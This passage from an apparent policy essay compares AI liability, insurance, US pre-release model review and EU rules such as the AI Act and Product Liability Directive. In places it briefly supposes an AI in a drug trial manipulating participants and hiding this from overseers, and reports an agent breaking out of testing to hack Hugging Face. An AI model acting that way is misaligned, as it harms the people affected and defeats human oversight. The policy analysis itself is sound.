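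Here, liability after harm protects less well than rules set in advance, because the harm is far larger than the company's assets and q may also be small. The state frontier laws partly make up for this, but a $1 million penalty would hardly sway a company deciding whether to spend $40 million.

The equivalence also fails for some harms that are much harder to notice. A job applicant may never learn that software unfairly rejected her, so q is close to zero however rich the employer is.

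### The case against rules in advance

Officials have to write one rule for many companies whose risks they can't see clearly. Suppose they require every company to take the $40 million precaution. That solves the problem of the company with only $3 billion. But if another company's model could do at most $1 billion of harm, the precaution prevents only $10 million of expected harm, and the rule wastes $30 million. A company whose model could do $50 billion of harm should probably take further precautions, which the rule doesn't require.

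In Shavell's numerical example, each person could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, and the regulator can't tell how much any given person could cause. The best single standard requires everyone to spend $86.12 on care, which is too much for anyone who could cause less than $55,000 of harm and too little for anyone who could cause more. Liability alone does better than this standard if each person has $80,000 and faces a 90% chance of a lawsuit, but worse if each has $60,000 and faces a 50% chance.

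Weil thinks regulators' ignorance is a particularly serious problem for frontier AI, because the labs understand the technology better than any agency does. Rules are also rigid. They are good at making companies adopt existing precautions, but nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe, and rules give companies little reason to find out. Delay also hurts people, such as patients who wait longer for a useful medical tool. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, has called for governments to regulate only actual harm.

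These arguments are good, but companies don't always know their own risks. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible for this summer's break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Shavell extends the model to a case where the regulator knows something about the danger that companies don't. Regulation then does better than liability if companies badly underestimate the risk.

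Rules set in advance don't have to be rigid or cause delays. The EU's Code of Practice lets each developer write its own safety framework, although a developer could abuse this by writing a weak one. The AI Act doesn't make frontier developers wait for approval, and litigation is slow. Weil concedes that judges may develop the law too slowly for AI, and wants legislatures to set the liability rules before cases reach court.

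Liability does not spare companies the patchwork of state rules they complain about, either. Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that the law on injuries varies considerably from state to state.

### Using both

In Shavell's model, the best policy often requires a company to meet a minimum standard and still pay for the harm it causes. Lawsuits push the more dangerous companies beyond the minimum, so the regulator can set it lower and waste less of the safer companies' money.

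In the example with $80,000 and a 90% chance of a lawsuit, the best standard falls from $86.12 to $70 when the regulator can also rely on lawsuits. Most people then spend more than the required $70. With $60,000 and a 50% chance, lawsuits are too weak to add anything, and the best standard stays at $86.12. Catastrophic AI risks look more like this second case, which is a reason to set strict minimum rules for frontier models in particular.

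Combining rules with liability works only if a company that follows the rules can still lose in court. Shavell observes that this is the general legal principle, so a developer that publishes everything California requires can still be liable for a defective product.

### Compulsory insurance

If a company can't pay for a disaster, a government could require it to buy insurance that covers the damage. If the company with only $3 billion had to insure against the full $10 billion, a fair premium, ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, would be $200 million without the precaution and $100 million with it. The precaution costs $40 million and would lower the premium by $100 million, so the company would buy it.

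This depends on the insurer being able to tell whether the company took the precaution. If it can't, it charges the same premium either way, so the company saves nothing by taking the precaution. The company then has even less reason to be careful than it had without insurance, a problem economists call moral hazard.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists ways for insurers to reduce the problem, such as making the company bear part of each loss, inspecting it, and refusing to cover it without certain safeguards. But insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers, or settled for box-ticking. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, doesn't expect the market to solve this unaided, and suggests requiring insurance only for catastrophic risks. Ideally, under this proposal, the major developers would jointly own one specialist insurer. The mandate would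 forbid a developer from insuring itself through a subsidiary, since that would leave the risk with the developer.

Weil would require developers to carry more insurance as their models' dangerous abilities grow. A developer that couldn't find affordable insurance, or replace it with enough of its own capital, couldn't deploy the model. Weil admits that this is partly regulation in advance. Underwriters would do some of an inspector's job, and they have little past data on AI catastrophes.

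Trout and Weil draw different lessons from nuclear power. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends a version of the nuclear liability system for frontier AI. The developer alone would be liable for a catastrophe, whether or not it had been careless, up to a fixed limit that it must insure. Weil objects to the limit because the public bears any loss above it. That may be tolerable for reactors, which engineers know how to make safe, but Weil argues that developers should bear the whole risk of a technology that nobody knows how to make safe. The objection seems right about incentives, though even without a legal limit a developer can't pay more than it has. Trout calls the scheme "not a substitute for regulation".

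### Punishing near misses

Weil's other main proposal is to charge companies for the disasters they narrowly avoid. For example, an AI system running a drug trial might trick and pressure people into taking part, and hide this from its overseers. If the drug injures 100 of them, at $100,000 each, the harm totals $10 million.

The jury also concludes that deploying this system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 victims would receive another $20 million in punitive damages, which are damages beyond the victim's losses. The company might be able to pay this $2 billion, though it could never pay for the catastrophe itself.

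The Hugging Face break-in shows why the idea appeals to people. Porcaro describes the stolen data as fairly benign, since the agent took answers to a test of hacking skill. Ordinary damages for that loss might be small, although an agent that can break into one company's systems might do far more harm at another company.

American law would have to change a good deal first. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they dislike awards that are a high multiple of the actual loss. In Weil's example, the award is 200 times the loss. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) argues that the plan may violate the constitutional right to due process, and that such awards would send companies a noisy signal about which risks to reduce. It proposes instead that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers according to their risk.

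The plan also depends on near misses. Weil concedes in *The limits of liability* (2024) that it would fail for a danger that gives no warning. A developer might also learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe any less likely. This is a serious problem because the plan would then reward the developer for removing the warnings. Weil proposes basing the award on how closely the small harm is correlated with the catastrophic risk, so that a developer gains little by reducing only the small harm, but a jury would find that correlation very hard to estimate.

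Even with these fixes, liability cannot address some harms. Weil mentions election interference, which rarely gives anyone a claim for damages, and harm caused by foreign developers with no assets in the country where the injury happens.

Politicians have become more interested in liability since the 2026 break-ins. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several senators from both parties are pushing for civil and criminal liability. Pringle (2026) reports in *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers* that the treasury secretary doesn't want the government to become a "liability shield" for AI labs.

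Much of the debate concerns strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it was careful. Kahn (2026) warns in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that the rule might not work, could curtail open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' markets. The last worry makes sense if a developer that must pay for its customers' mistakes would rather run their businesses itself.

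### Europe's own liability law

Virkkunen's contrast between European rules and American court cases leaves out European liability law, which is about to get stronger. The revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), counts software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

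Suppose a company launches a chatbot in France in January 2027, and a teenager there suffers a medically recognised psychological injury after using it. Her parents would have to prove that the chatbot was defective, that she suffered the injury, and that the defect caused it, but they wouldn't have to prove that the company was careless.

The directive helps the parents prove their case. If their claim is plausible, the judge can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, and presumes a defect if the company refuses. The judge also presumes a defect if the chatbot didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury. If the technology makes a defect or a causal link excessively difficult to prove, the parents may need to show only that it is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. It can't use its terms of service to limit what it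 owes, as Character.AI reportedly tried to do with its $100 cap.

European law already combines rules set in advance with liability after harm, much as Shavell recommends. A company that breaks an advance rule may be fined and then find it harder to defend itself if the victim sues. Lawyers will probably argue over which of the AI Act's duties count as product safety rules for this purpose.

The directive has large gaps for AI, though. Only people can claim under it, so a hacked company like Hugging Face couldn't, and it doesn't cover damage to property used only for work. A company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence may tempt a developer whose model behaves in a way no researcher predicted. A company can also escape liability by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service.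 A model that breaks out during testing may therefore fall outside the directive, as it may fall outside the AI Act.

Victims may also have to wait for their governments to implement the directive. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that Austria's government still hadn't sent parliament a bill to do so. Januschewsky, who builds software in Austria, expects the directive to matter more than the AI Act to small software firms there.

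In 2022 the Commission also proposed the AI Liability Directive, to help people claim compensation when they would otherwise struggle to prove who was at fault and what caused their loss. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, reports that commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed "big reluctance" among national governments and said that the AI Act and the revised product directive already address some of the same issues.

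Several members of the European Parliament want to revive the withdrawn AI Liability Directive. Brando Benifei described the gaps left by its withdrawal to Jahangir (2026) for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, and Soares cites his point that fines can punish a company without compensating its victims. Virkkunen is confident that the AI Act can deal with rogue agents. She may be right about prevention, if the Act applies to testing at all, but the Act doesn't compensate a hacked business for its losses.

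Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wants a new liability law that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative who helped lead Parliament's work on the AI omnibus, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook.

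## Washington's case against AI rules and its own control of model releases

At Chapel Hill, American officials urged other governments to write as few new AI rules as possible. Less than three months earlier, their administration had barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's most capable models, and Anthropic responded by switching them off for everyone. By September, federal officials were also examining other companies' models before release.

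### The arguments at Chapel Hill

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), made the main case against new rules. He told ministers not to treat every emerging technology as "a first-of-its-kind policy problem" and to write new rules only for "novel" situations, according to Insurance Journal's *US Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation at G20 Tech Meeting* (2026).

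This is a sensible way to regulate many uses of AI. If a bank uses software to decide who gets a loan, the banking regulator already has rules on lending and staff who know how banks go wrong. A new AI agency would have to learn this. But a general-purpose model doesn't belong to any one sector, since the same model can help a bank, a chemist and a hacker. When OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face, no sector regulator was responsible for checking beforehand that the test environment was secure. A model escaping from its tests is surely a novel situation, so Kratsios's rule would allow new regulation for it.

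David Sacks, an outside adviser to Trump on AI, told the ministers that there was already "a thicket of laws that apply to AI" (Curi, 2026, *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*). He concluded that AI doesn't need a new regulator. Virkkunen made a similar observation about American law that week, but took it to mean that the United States isn't so different from Europe.

According to Axios, Elon Musk told Kratsios by video that new things should be "default legal as opposed to default illegal", and that in the EU they are generally illegal by default. For AI this is mostly wrong. The AI Act bans a short list of practices, and a company can release even a frontier model in Europe without asking permission. His claim is more accurate for cars, which need official approval before sale in Europe, while manufacturers in the United States certify their own. He could also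 fairly complain about delay, because a legal product may reach Europeans weeks late while the company's lawyers finish the paperwork.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia asked governments to "regulate practical and actual harm" and leave theoretical harm alone, according to The Star. He thought companies should take responsibility for developing the technology safely. Gizmodo's *AI CEOs Try to Persuade World Leaders* reports that he thought the worst outcome would be for a country to fail to adopt AI and be left behind, and that he warned that talking about AI "with fear, with uncertainty" could lead to this.

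Huang is right that delay has drawbacks, but waiting for actual harm works badly if the harm could exceed the company's assets, as in Shavell's model. AI agents have already broken into real companies' systems, so a rule requiring secure test environments would pass Huang's own test. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies need, which gives Huang a commercial reason to want rapid adoption, though this doesn't make his argument wrong.

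Sam Altman of OpenAI partly disagreed with Huang. He called using AI "non-negotiable" but added, "Worry is warranted. Worry is how we anticipate problems," according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders urge G20 to embrace AI despite risks*. In an interview for Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), he criticised both "doomerism" and "blind optimism", and said working closely with government safety institutes would matter more as models improve.

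Altman dissented only in part. He told the ministers that OpenAI wanted to put "sufficient constraints" on its system to avoid catastrophic risks, which leaves the constraints to OpenAI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind went further and asked the G20 officials to set up safety tests for AI systems. Critics of the leading labs suspect that such tests would favor those labs, because a company with thousands of staff can handle official testing more easily than a small competitor.

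### What the ministers adopted

The words "artificial intelligence" don't appear anywhere in the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies*. The four-page text covers emerging technologies in general, and most of it concerns research funding, test environments and government purchasing. Regulation comes up mainly in the last part, where the ministers aim to:

- apply existing sector-specific rules to new technologies "where appropriate"
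- focus any new regulation on "novel considerations" that existing law can't adequately address, and use it to fill gaps without duplicating protections
- keep the rules clear and predictable, and update those that no longer fit the technology
- consider the cost of delayed adoption "among other factors"

Bloomberg's report, carried in The Star, described the principles as a call to "avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI governance". Neither the adopted principles nor the ministerial statement published with them contains that call, although a White House official had told Reuters before the meeting that the US would press members not to set up new organisations to oversee AI development. Bloomberg's reporters may have relied on an earlier draft, or on what American officials told them about their aims.

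The wording on new regulation may also have softened. Kratsios's prepared remarks described an agreement to "reserve new regulation for novel considerations", GDN Online reported at the start of the meeting. In the adopted text, the ministers only aim to "focus" it there. That wording still allows some new regulation of familiar problems, which "reserve" would have ruled out.

In their statement, the G20 ministers support "sector-specific, risk-based approaches" to deploying technology "where appropriate". The Commission also describes its AI Act as risk-based. The ministers warn that outdated or inflexible rules can unintentionally restrict innovation, and they aim to build "sovereign policy frameworks informed by" the principles.

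The statement is also more cautious on copyright than the American hosts were. Gizmodo reports that Lutnick argued at the meeting for letting AI companies train models on copyrighted work. The ministers agreed only that each member should resolve the question through its own legal processes.

### What the EU endorsed, and whether it conflicts with the AI Act

Neither document lists the members that agreed to it. Both begin in the name of the G20 ministers who met in Chapel Hill, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) describes both as consensus texts. Since the EU is a full member and Lutnick said everyone had agreed, the EU probably endorsed both documents as written. It did not endorse the stronger American position that officials had described to reporters beforehand.

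The adopted text doesn't legally conflict with the AI Act. It is non-binding and allows for each member's "respective legal frameworks", and the ministers wanted governments to apply it flexibly. How well the Act fits the spirit of the principles varies by provision.

The Act's duties for frontier models fit quite well because they filled a gap. No earlier EU law required a developer to check whether its model could escape human control. The rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, could have duplicated older safety laws, but the Commission can now waive requirements that duplicate another EU law, which is very close to what the ministers recommend.

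The rules for AI in hiring are harder to reconcile with the principles. European employers must already obey discrimination and data protection laws, so an American official could call the extra rules duplication. A European official could reply that those laws mostly help after an unfair decision, while the AI Act also covers how a company builds the software. The phrase "adequately address" allows both readings.

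European politicians will probably quote the principles in domestic debates. An opponent of a new AI liability law could cite the preference for existing rules, while a supporter could point out that current rules leave a gap for hacked businesses. If the G20's leaders adopt the principles in Florida on 14 and 15 December, the text will gain political weight but still won't be binding.

### How the United States reviews models before release

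President Trump created the American system of pre-release review with an executive order on 2 June 2026. Its full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The system works roughly like this:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
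3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered.
4. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days.
5. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early, so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to its other trusted partners, though news reports usually describe them as a period before public release. If a company shared a model with the government on 1 March, with trusted partners on 31 March and with the public in May, officials would see it about two months before the public did.

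The government chooses which models to review based only on their hacking ability. Its reviews might not cover a model that is mediocre at hacking but good at helping people design dangerous biological viruses, or a chatbot that manipulates people. The EU's list of systemic risks includes all three dangers.

A rejected draft from May would have allowed a much longer period of access, up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes the draft's testing as mandatory. BGR doesn't list a change from mandatory to voluntary testing among the notable differences between the draft and the signed order, so the draft may have been less strict than that description suggests.

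Nothing in the final order's section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so it doesn't let members of the public sue to make the government review a model, or developers sue over a review they think was unfair.

#### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days to work out the details of the framework. The White House said on 3 August that they had met the deadline, but it didn't publish the framework. Outside observers had expected to read it because the order classifies the hacking test but not the framework. A White House official conceded that the framework was unclassified but said "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

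Some secrecy is reasonable, because a developer could try to keep its model just below a published threshold, and details of the tests might help hackers. But the framework should also cover how officials protect a company's secrets and who gets early access, and the government could explain most of that without helping an attacker. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision not to publish the framework "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

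OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and several smaller companies went to Washington on 4 August to review the draft framework. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wants the White House to publish it, and that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Start-ups that haven't seen the draft can't easily plan for rules their larger competitors have already read.

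The review also leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) reports that two people at the August meeting confirmed the government would not test such models for now. This spares smaller developers a burden. But the case for checking open-weight models before release is stronger, because nobody can take them back once thousands of people have downloaded them, whereas a company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers.

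#### How voluntary the review is

The government was reviewing models before the framework existed. In June it pressed OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, and the company at first gave the model only to selected partners. 高 reports that officials approved each partner's access individually. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, after what it described as a green light from government leaders. Altman said the company had made many changes during the talks but didn't specify them, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026).

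Later in the summer the administration reviewed OpenAI's Astra, the company's first model to reach the "critical" level for hacking ability on OpenAI's own scale. OpenAI says a model at that level needs stronger safeguards during development and before release. Altman noted that the review was voluntary but told Axios that "we of course did it." He called the review a "productive process."

The "of course" is understandable because every American developer knew by then what had happened to Anthropic in June. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described the system as "soft compliance". The programme is officially voluntary, but Ji thinks a company can't really refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security.

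### The June order against Anthropic

On 12 June, shortly after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring it to get a Commerce Department licence before letting any foreign national use either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

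An online service cannot easily check every user's nationality. Anthropic removed both models for everyone, including Americans, on the day of the letter.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department require one company to get a licence for a particular export without issuing a public rule. Normally, the department publishes rules that tell all companies which exports need a licence. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is an existing regulation on civilian technology that foreign intelligence services could use.

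It is unclear whether these export laws cover the use of a chatbot. When someone in Paris questions a model on a server in Virginia, the answer reaches Paris but the model stays in Virginia. An essay in the Harvard Law Review discusses whether the company running the model has then exported anything. If it has, the Commerce Department needs no new law from Congress to decide which foreigners may use a powerful American model. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export law unprecedented.

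The restrictions ended in two steps. In late June the department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for approved organisations and its own foreign staff, after Lutnick decided the company had appropriate safeguards. Anthropic had also promised to work with the government on how it would release such models, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. By then Anthropic had added cybersecurity safeguards to the models.

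The United States got a frontier model off the market worldwide in a day. The Commission can order a model withdrawn in the EU but has never done so. The American order also led Anthropic to change its product, but Anthropic had no published standard to meet and had to negotiate with the official who had issued the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

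Europeans lost access along with everyone else, even though their governments are American allies. Virkkunen responded that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", and the Commission warned against measures that discriminate against partners, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). She also saw the episode as evidence that Europe needed to rely less on foreign technology.

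### Disagreements inside the administration

The Commerce Department and OSTP hosted the Chapel Hill meeting together while competing for control of AI policy. Curi reports that Commerce has most of the practical power because it runs export controls and the government's AI testing centre. One source familiar with the administration's thinking dismissed OSTP as a shop of "thinkers". A White House spokesperson called the report of a split "fake news".

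They had at least one substantial question to settle, because the administration was considering an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that supervises American stockbrokers under government oversight. In the same week, it urged other countries not to create any new regulatory bodies. The missing sentence in the Carolina Principles is therefore somewhat useful to the Americans too.

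No single person was in charge of the review system, either. As of August, the national cyber director, the treasury secretary and the commerce secretary were reportedly leading the work together. Five Democratic senators had written to the White House asking what standards it used to judge models and what justified the restrictions on Anthropic. They wanted Congress to replace changing instructions from the White House with public rules.

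Trump's own position has been unclear. At the United Nations in September, he said the United States rejected a global approach to AI, while the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for international cooperation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). He has been more open to working with China alone. After his summit with President Xi Jinping that month, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The Chinese account was that both countries should keep AI "always under human control".

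The remark shows that Trump no longer treats limits on AI as a purely European idea, though he may see a deal with one rival as quite different from rules that many governments write together. The remark is not evidence of a guardrail, because nobody has said what either country must do.

### The EU's plan for testing and early access

When Axios asked about testing models before release, Virkkunen mentioned a European "blueprint". The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 7 July, describes this blueprint, which mostly concerns who gets early access to powerful models. The plan assigns testing to two separate projects, whereas the Americans combined early access and testing in one framework.

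The Blueprint for structured access, due by the end of 2026, will suggest how a developer can decide which European organisations should get early access to models with strong hacking abilities, and what security those organisations need. A hospital network or electricity company could then search its own systems for weaknesses before criminals get a similar model. The Commission complains in the plan that companies and foreign governments currently make these choices without clear criteria.

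Europe's weak position explains the complaint. Most frontier developers are American, and the EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model three months late, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). The blueprint is also supposed to include a plan in case a company or a non-EU government cuts off access. The Commission published this idea less than a month after the June order, presumably with that order in mind.

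The Commission wants to set up a European centre in 2027 that can evaluate frontier models, including their hacking abilities. It admits that most leading outside evaluators are based elsewhere. The centre would advise the AI Office and help companies follow the Code of Practice, but it wouldn't certify models or decide whether a company could release one. A separate platform, due by the end of 2026, will help organisations test how well AI works for defending their systems. It isn't meant to check whether models comply with the AI Act.

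Virkkunen told reporters that the plan would not involve new legislation, according to The Record. The Commission says in the plan that the blueprint will create no new obligations for developers. The Commission couldn't fine OpenAI just for ignoring its advice on early access. But the AI Act still requires the company to reduce systemic risks, and the Code of Practice suggests releasing a model in stages as one way to do that.

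The American and European arrangements compare like this:

| | US voluntary review | US export order | EU access blueprint | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None | Binding, with criminal and civil penalties | None; guidance only | Binding, with fines and recalls |
| Publicity | Framework unpublished; threshold classified | A private letter, which Bloomberg obtained and published | Due by the end of 2026 | Published law and Code of Practice |
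| Appeal | No enforceable rights under the order | A licence application, with limited review in court | No binding decision to appeal | The EU's courts |
| Durability | Until a president revokes it | 18 days, though Commerce could send another letter | Until the Commission changes it | Until Parliament and the member states change it |

In practice, the American review is ahead of the European plan. Federal officials have tested several frontier models before release, and OpenAI changed at least one of them as a result. European officials have been asking companies how they test their models, but the EU's own testing centre doesn't exist yet. American officials who find a serious flaw also have an advantage over their European counterparts, because the developer is usually an American company that needs the government's goodwill.

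The European system has the advantage of giving companies more legal certainty. A developer can read its duties in advance, learn why the Commission has acted against it and ask a judge to overturn the decision. Anthropic had much weaker protection in June. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary rules for challenging federal agencies in court, so the company would probably have had to argue that Commerce had exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution. Such a lawsuit could easily have lasted longer than the order.

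The American review could also disappear quickly. In January 2025, within days of returning to office, Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring AI companies to safety-test their models and share the results with the government. A later president could revoke Trump's order just as easily. The EU can weaken the AI Act, as it did with the omnibus, but only after Parliament and the member states agree on a new text.

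### Whether these controls are guardrails in Virkkunen's sense

Both the voluntary review and the export order are guardrails if the term means any binding or practical limit. The order was binding, and the review has limited when and how OpenAI released its models, even though OpenAI was legally free to ignore it. If companies could refuse a review without consequence and it never led to a change, it would be closer to a consultation.

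But these actions don't fit Virkkunen's explanation that American guardrails often come from court cases. No one sued Anthropic over Fable 5, and officials examined Astra before the public could use it. The United States acted before harm occurred, as Europe tries to do, and went further than the AI Act by examining a model before release and, in OpenAI's case, approving the release.

The controls also protect somewhat different people from different things. The AI Act is meant to protect everyone in the EU from a range of dangers, including threats to their rights. The American review focuses on hacking and national security. The export order was narrower still, because its legal aim was to keep foreigners, including Virkkunen's own voters, away from the models. She objected to the order at the time, so she is unlikely to have meant it as an example of Europe and America reaching the same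 result.

The US government chose these controls and can drop them, so they also do not support the headline claim that guardrails are coming to the United States whatever its government wants. If a president lost interest in testing frontier models, neither a state attorney general nor an injured user could use Trump's order to make the reviews continue.

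## Whether other countries follow the European model

A chatbot in Seoul might tell users that they are talking to a machine for several reasons. Korean legislators may have taken that requirement from the AI Act. The company may have written the notice for its European users and kept it on everywhere. Or Korean legislators may have worried about deceptive chatbots independently of the AI Act and chosen the obvious remedy.

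An AI rule in South Korea protects people equally well whether the country copied it from Europe or came up with it independently, but Europe deserves no credit in the second case. Virkkunen describes the United States as arriving at similar rules on its own, so she could be right that guardrails are coming there even if no country is copying the EU.

European law also reaches many foreign companies directly. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation*, complains that the Act binds any provider in the world whose models or systems reach users in the EU, which puts much of the cost on American companies. Following the Act in Europe is a condition of doing business there, but the Brussels effect means following European rules where EU law doesn't require it, as OpenAI would if it applied one in Chicago.

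### Bradford's five conditions

*The Brussels Effect*, a 2012 article by Columbia University law professor Anu Bradford, argued that the EU exports its standards without needing international institutions or other nations' cooperation. Companies that want European customers have to meet European rules, which are often the strictest in the world. They often sell the same products elsewhere rather than make versions that meet laxer rules. Governments may copy the rules too, sometimes because companies that already follow them lobby for it.

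In a later interview, Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, listed five conditions that all have to hold:

- The market is so large that companies can't afford to leave it.
- The government has the expertise and institutions to regulate well.
- It has the political will to set strict rules.
- The rules apply to something that can't easily move away. Consumers stay where they live, while capital can go to another country.
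- Companies find it too costly or difficult to split the product by market.

The last condition explains why only some European rules spread. A merger can't go ahead in one country and not in another, so a European veto can stop it worldwide. In other cases, a company could make a separate version of its product for Europe, but doing so would be uneconomic or damage its global brand.

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) applied a version of this theory to the draft AI Act three months before ChatGPT appeared, when the draft had no rules for general-purpose models. It tentatively forecast that companies would apply parts of the Act abroad and that other governments would copy parts of it. It also said lawmakers might add rules for large general-purpose models, which they later did.

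The first condition, a large market, clearly holds for consumer chatbots, since OpenAI would be reluctant to give up more than 150 million European users. This condition depends on where the customers are, so it holds even though the EU has only about 5% of the world's AI computing power, compared with 75% in the United States, according to *The EU's Tech Regulation Paradox is Getting Harder to Ignore* (Scott, 2026).

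Siegmann and Anderljung were too optimistic about regulatory capacity. They expected the EU's skill at writing rules to make the Act easier to enforce and follow. The late technical standards and the AI Office's small staff suggest otherwise.

The Act is still stricter on paper than any American AI law, as they expected. They also thought a "Washington effect" was unlikely, because the United States probably wouldn't pass tougher legislation than the EU. But the Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic had such an effect through the mechanism Bradford describes for EU rules, because the company couldn't easily split its users by nationality.

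Consumers can't easily move out of reach of the EU's rules, but developers can launch elsewhere first. The Commission will also hesitate to order the withdrawal of an American model if European hospitals and companies rely on it and have no good substitute.

### Which duties spread with the model

Siegmann and Anderljung call splitting a product "forking". A developer that needs different training data for Europe has to fork early and maintain two systems, which is expensive. Forking late can be very cheap. When European rules on driver assistance changed, Tesla used a software update to cut back Autopilot there and left it unchanged elsewhere.

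Nobody wants to pay for a frontier training run twice. But this only helps Europe's rules spread if they affect the model itself, and many of the AI Act's duties don't:

| Duty | Could a company limit it to Europe? |
|---|---|
| Testing a model for dangerous abilities | Hardly, if the same model serves everyone |
| Protecting the model from theft | Hardly, since a thief would go for the least protected copy |
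| Making a model safer through training | Only by maintaining a separate version |
| Blocking dangerous requests with a filter | Yes, by checking where the user is |
| Telling people they are talking to AI | Yes, by changing the interface |
| Reporting incidents to the AI Office | Yes |
| Withdrawing a model | Yes, by blocking European users |

The testing and security requirements in the EU's AI Act are the ones most likely to benefit people outside the EU. The EU deserves only part of the credit, because Anthropic and OpenAI both published safety frameworks in 2023, before the Act became law. The Act does make it harder for companies to abandon such commitments.

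So far, the Act has had little visible effect on what companies tell their users. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that chatbot makers still use the vocabulary of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, in their privacy documents. Only Mistral, a French company, explicitly mentioned the AI Act. This is fairly weak evidence against a Brussels effect, because a company would probably describe its safety tests outside its privacy documents, and the Commission couldn't yet fine anyone under the Act's rules for models.

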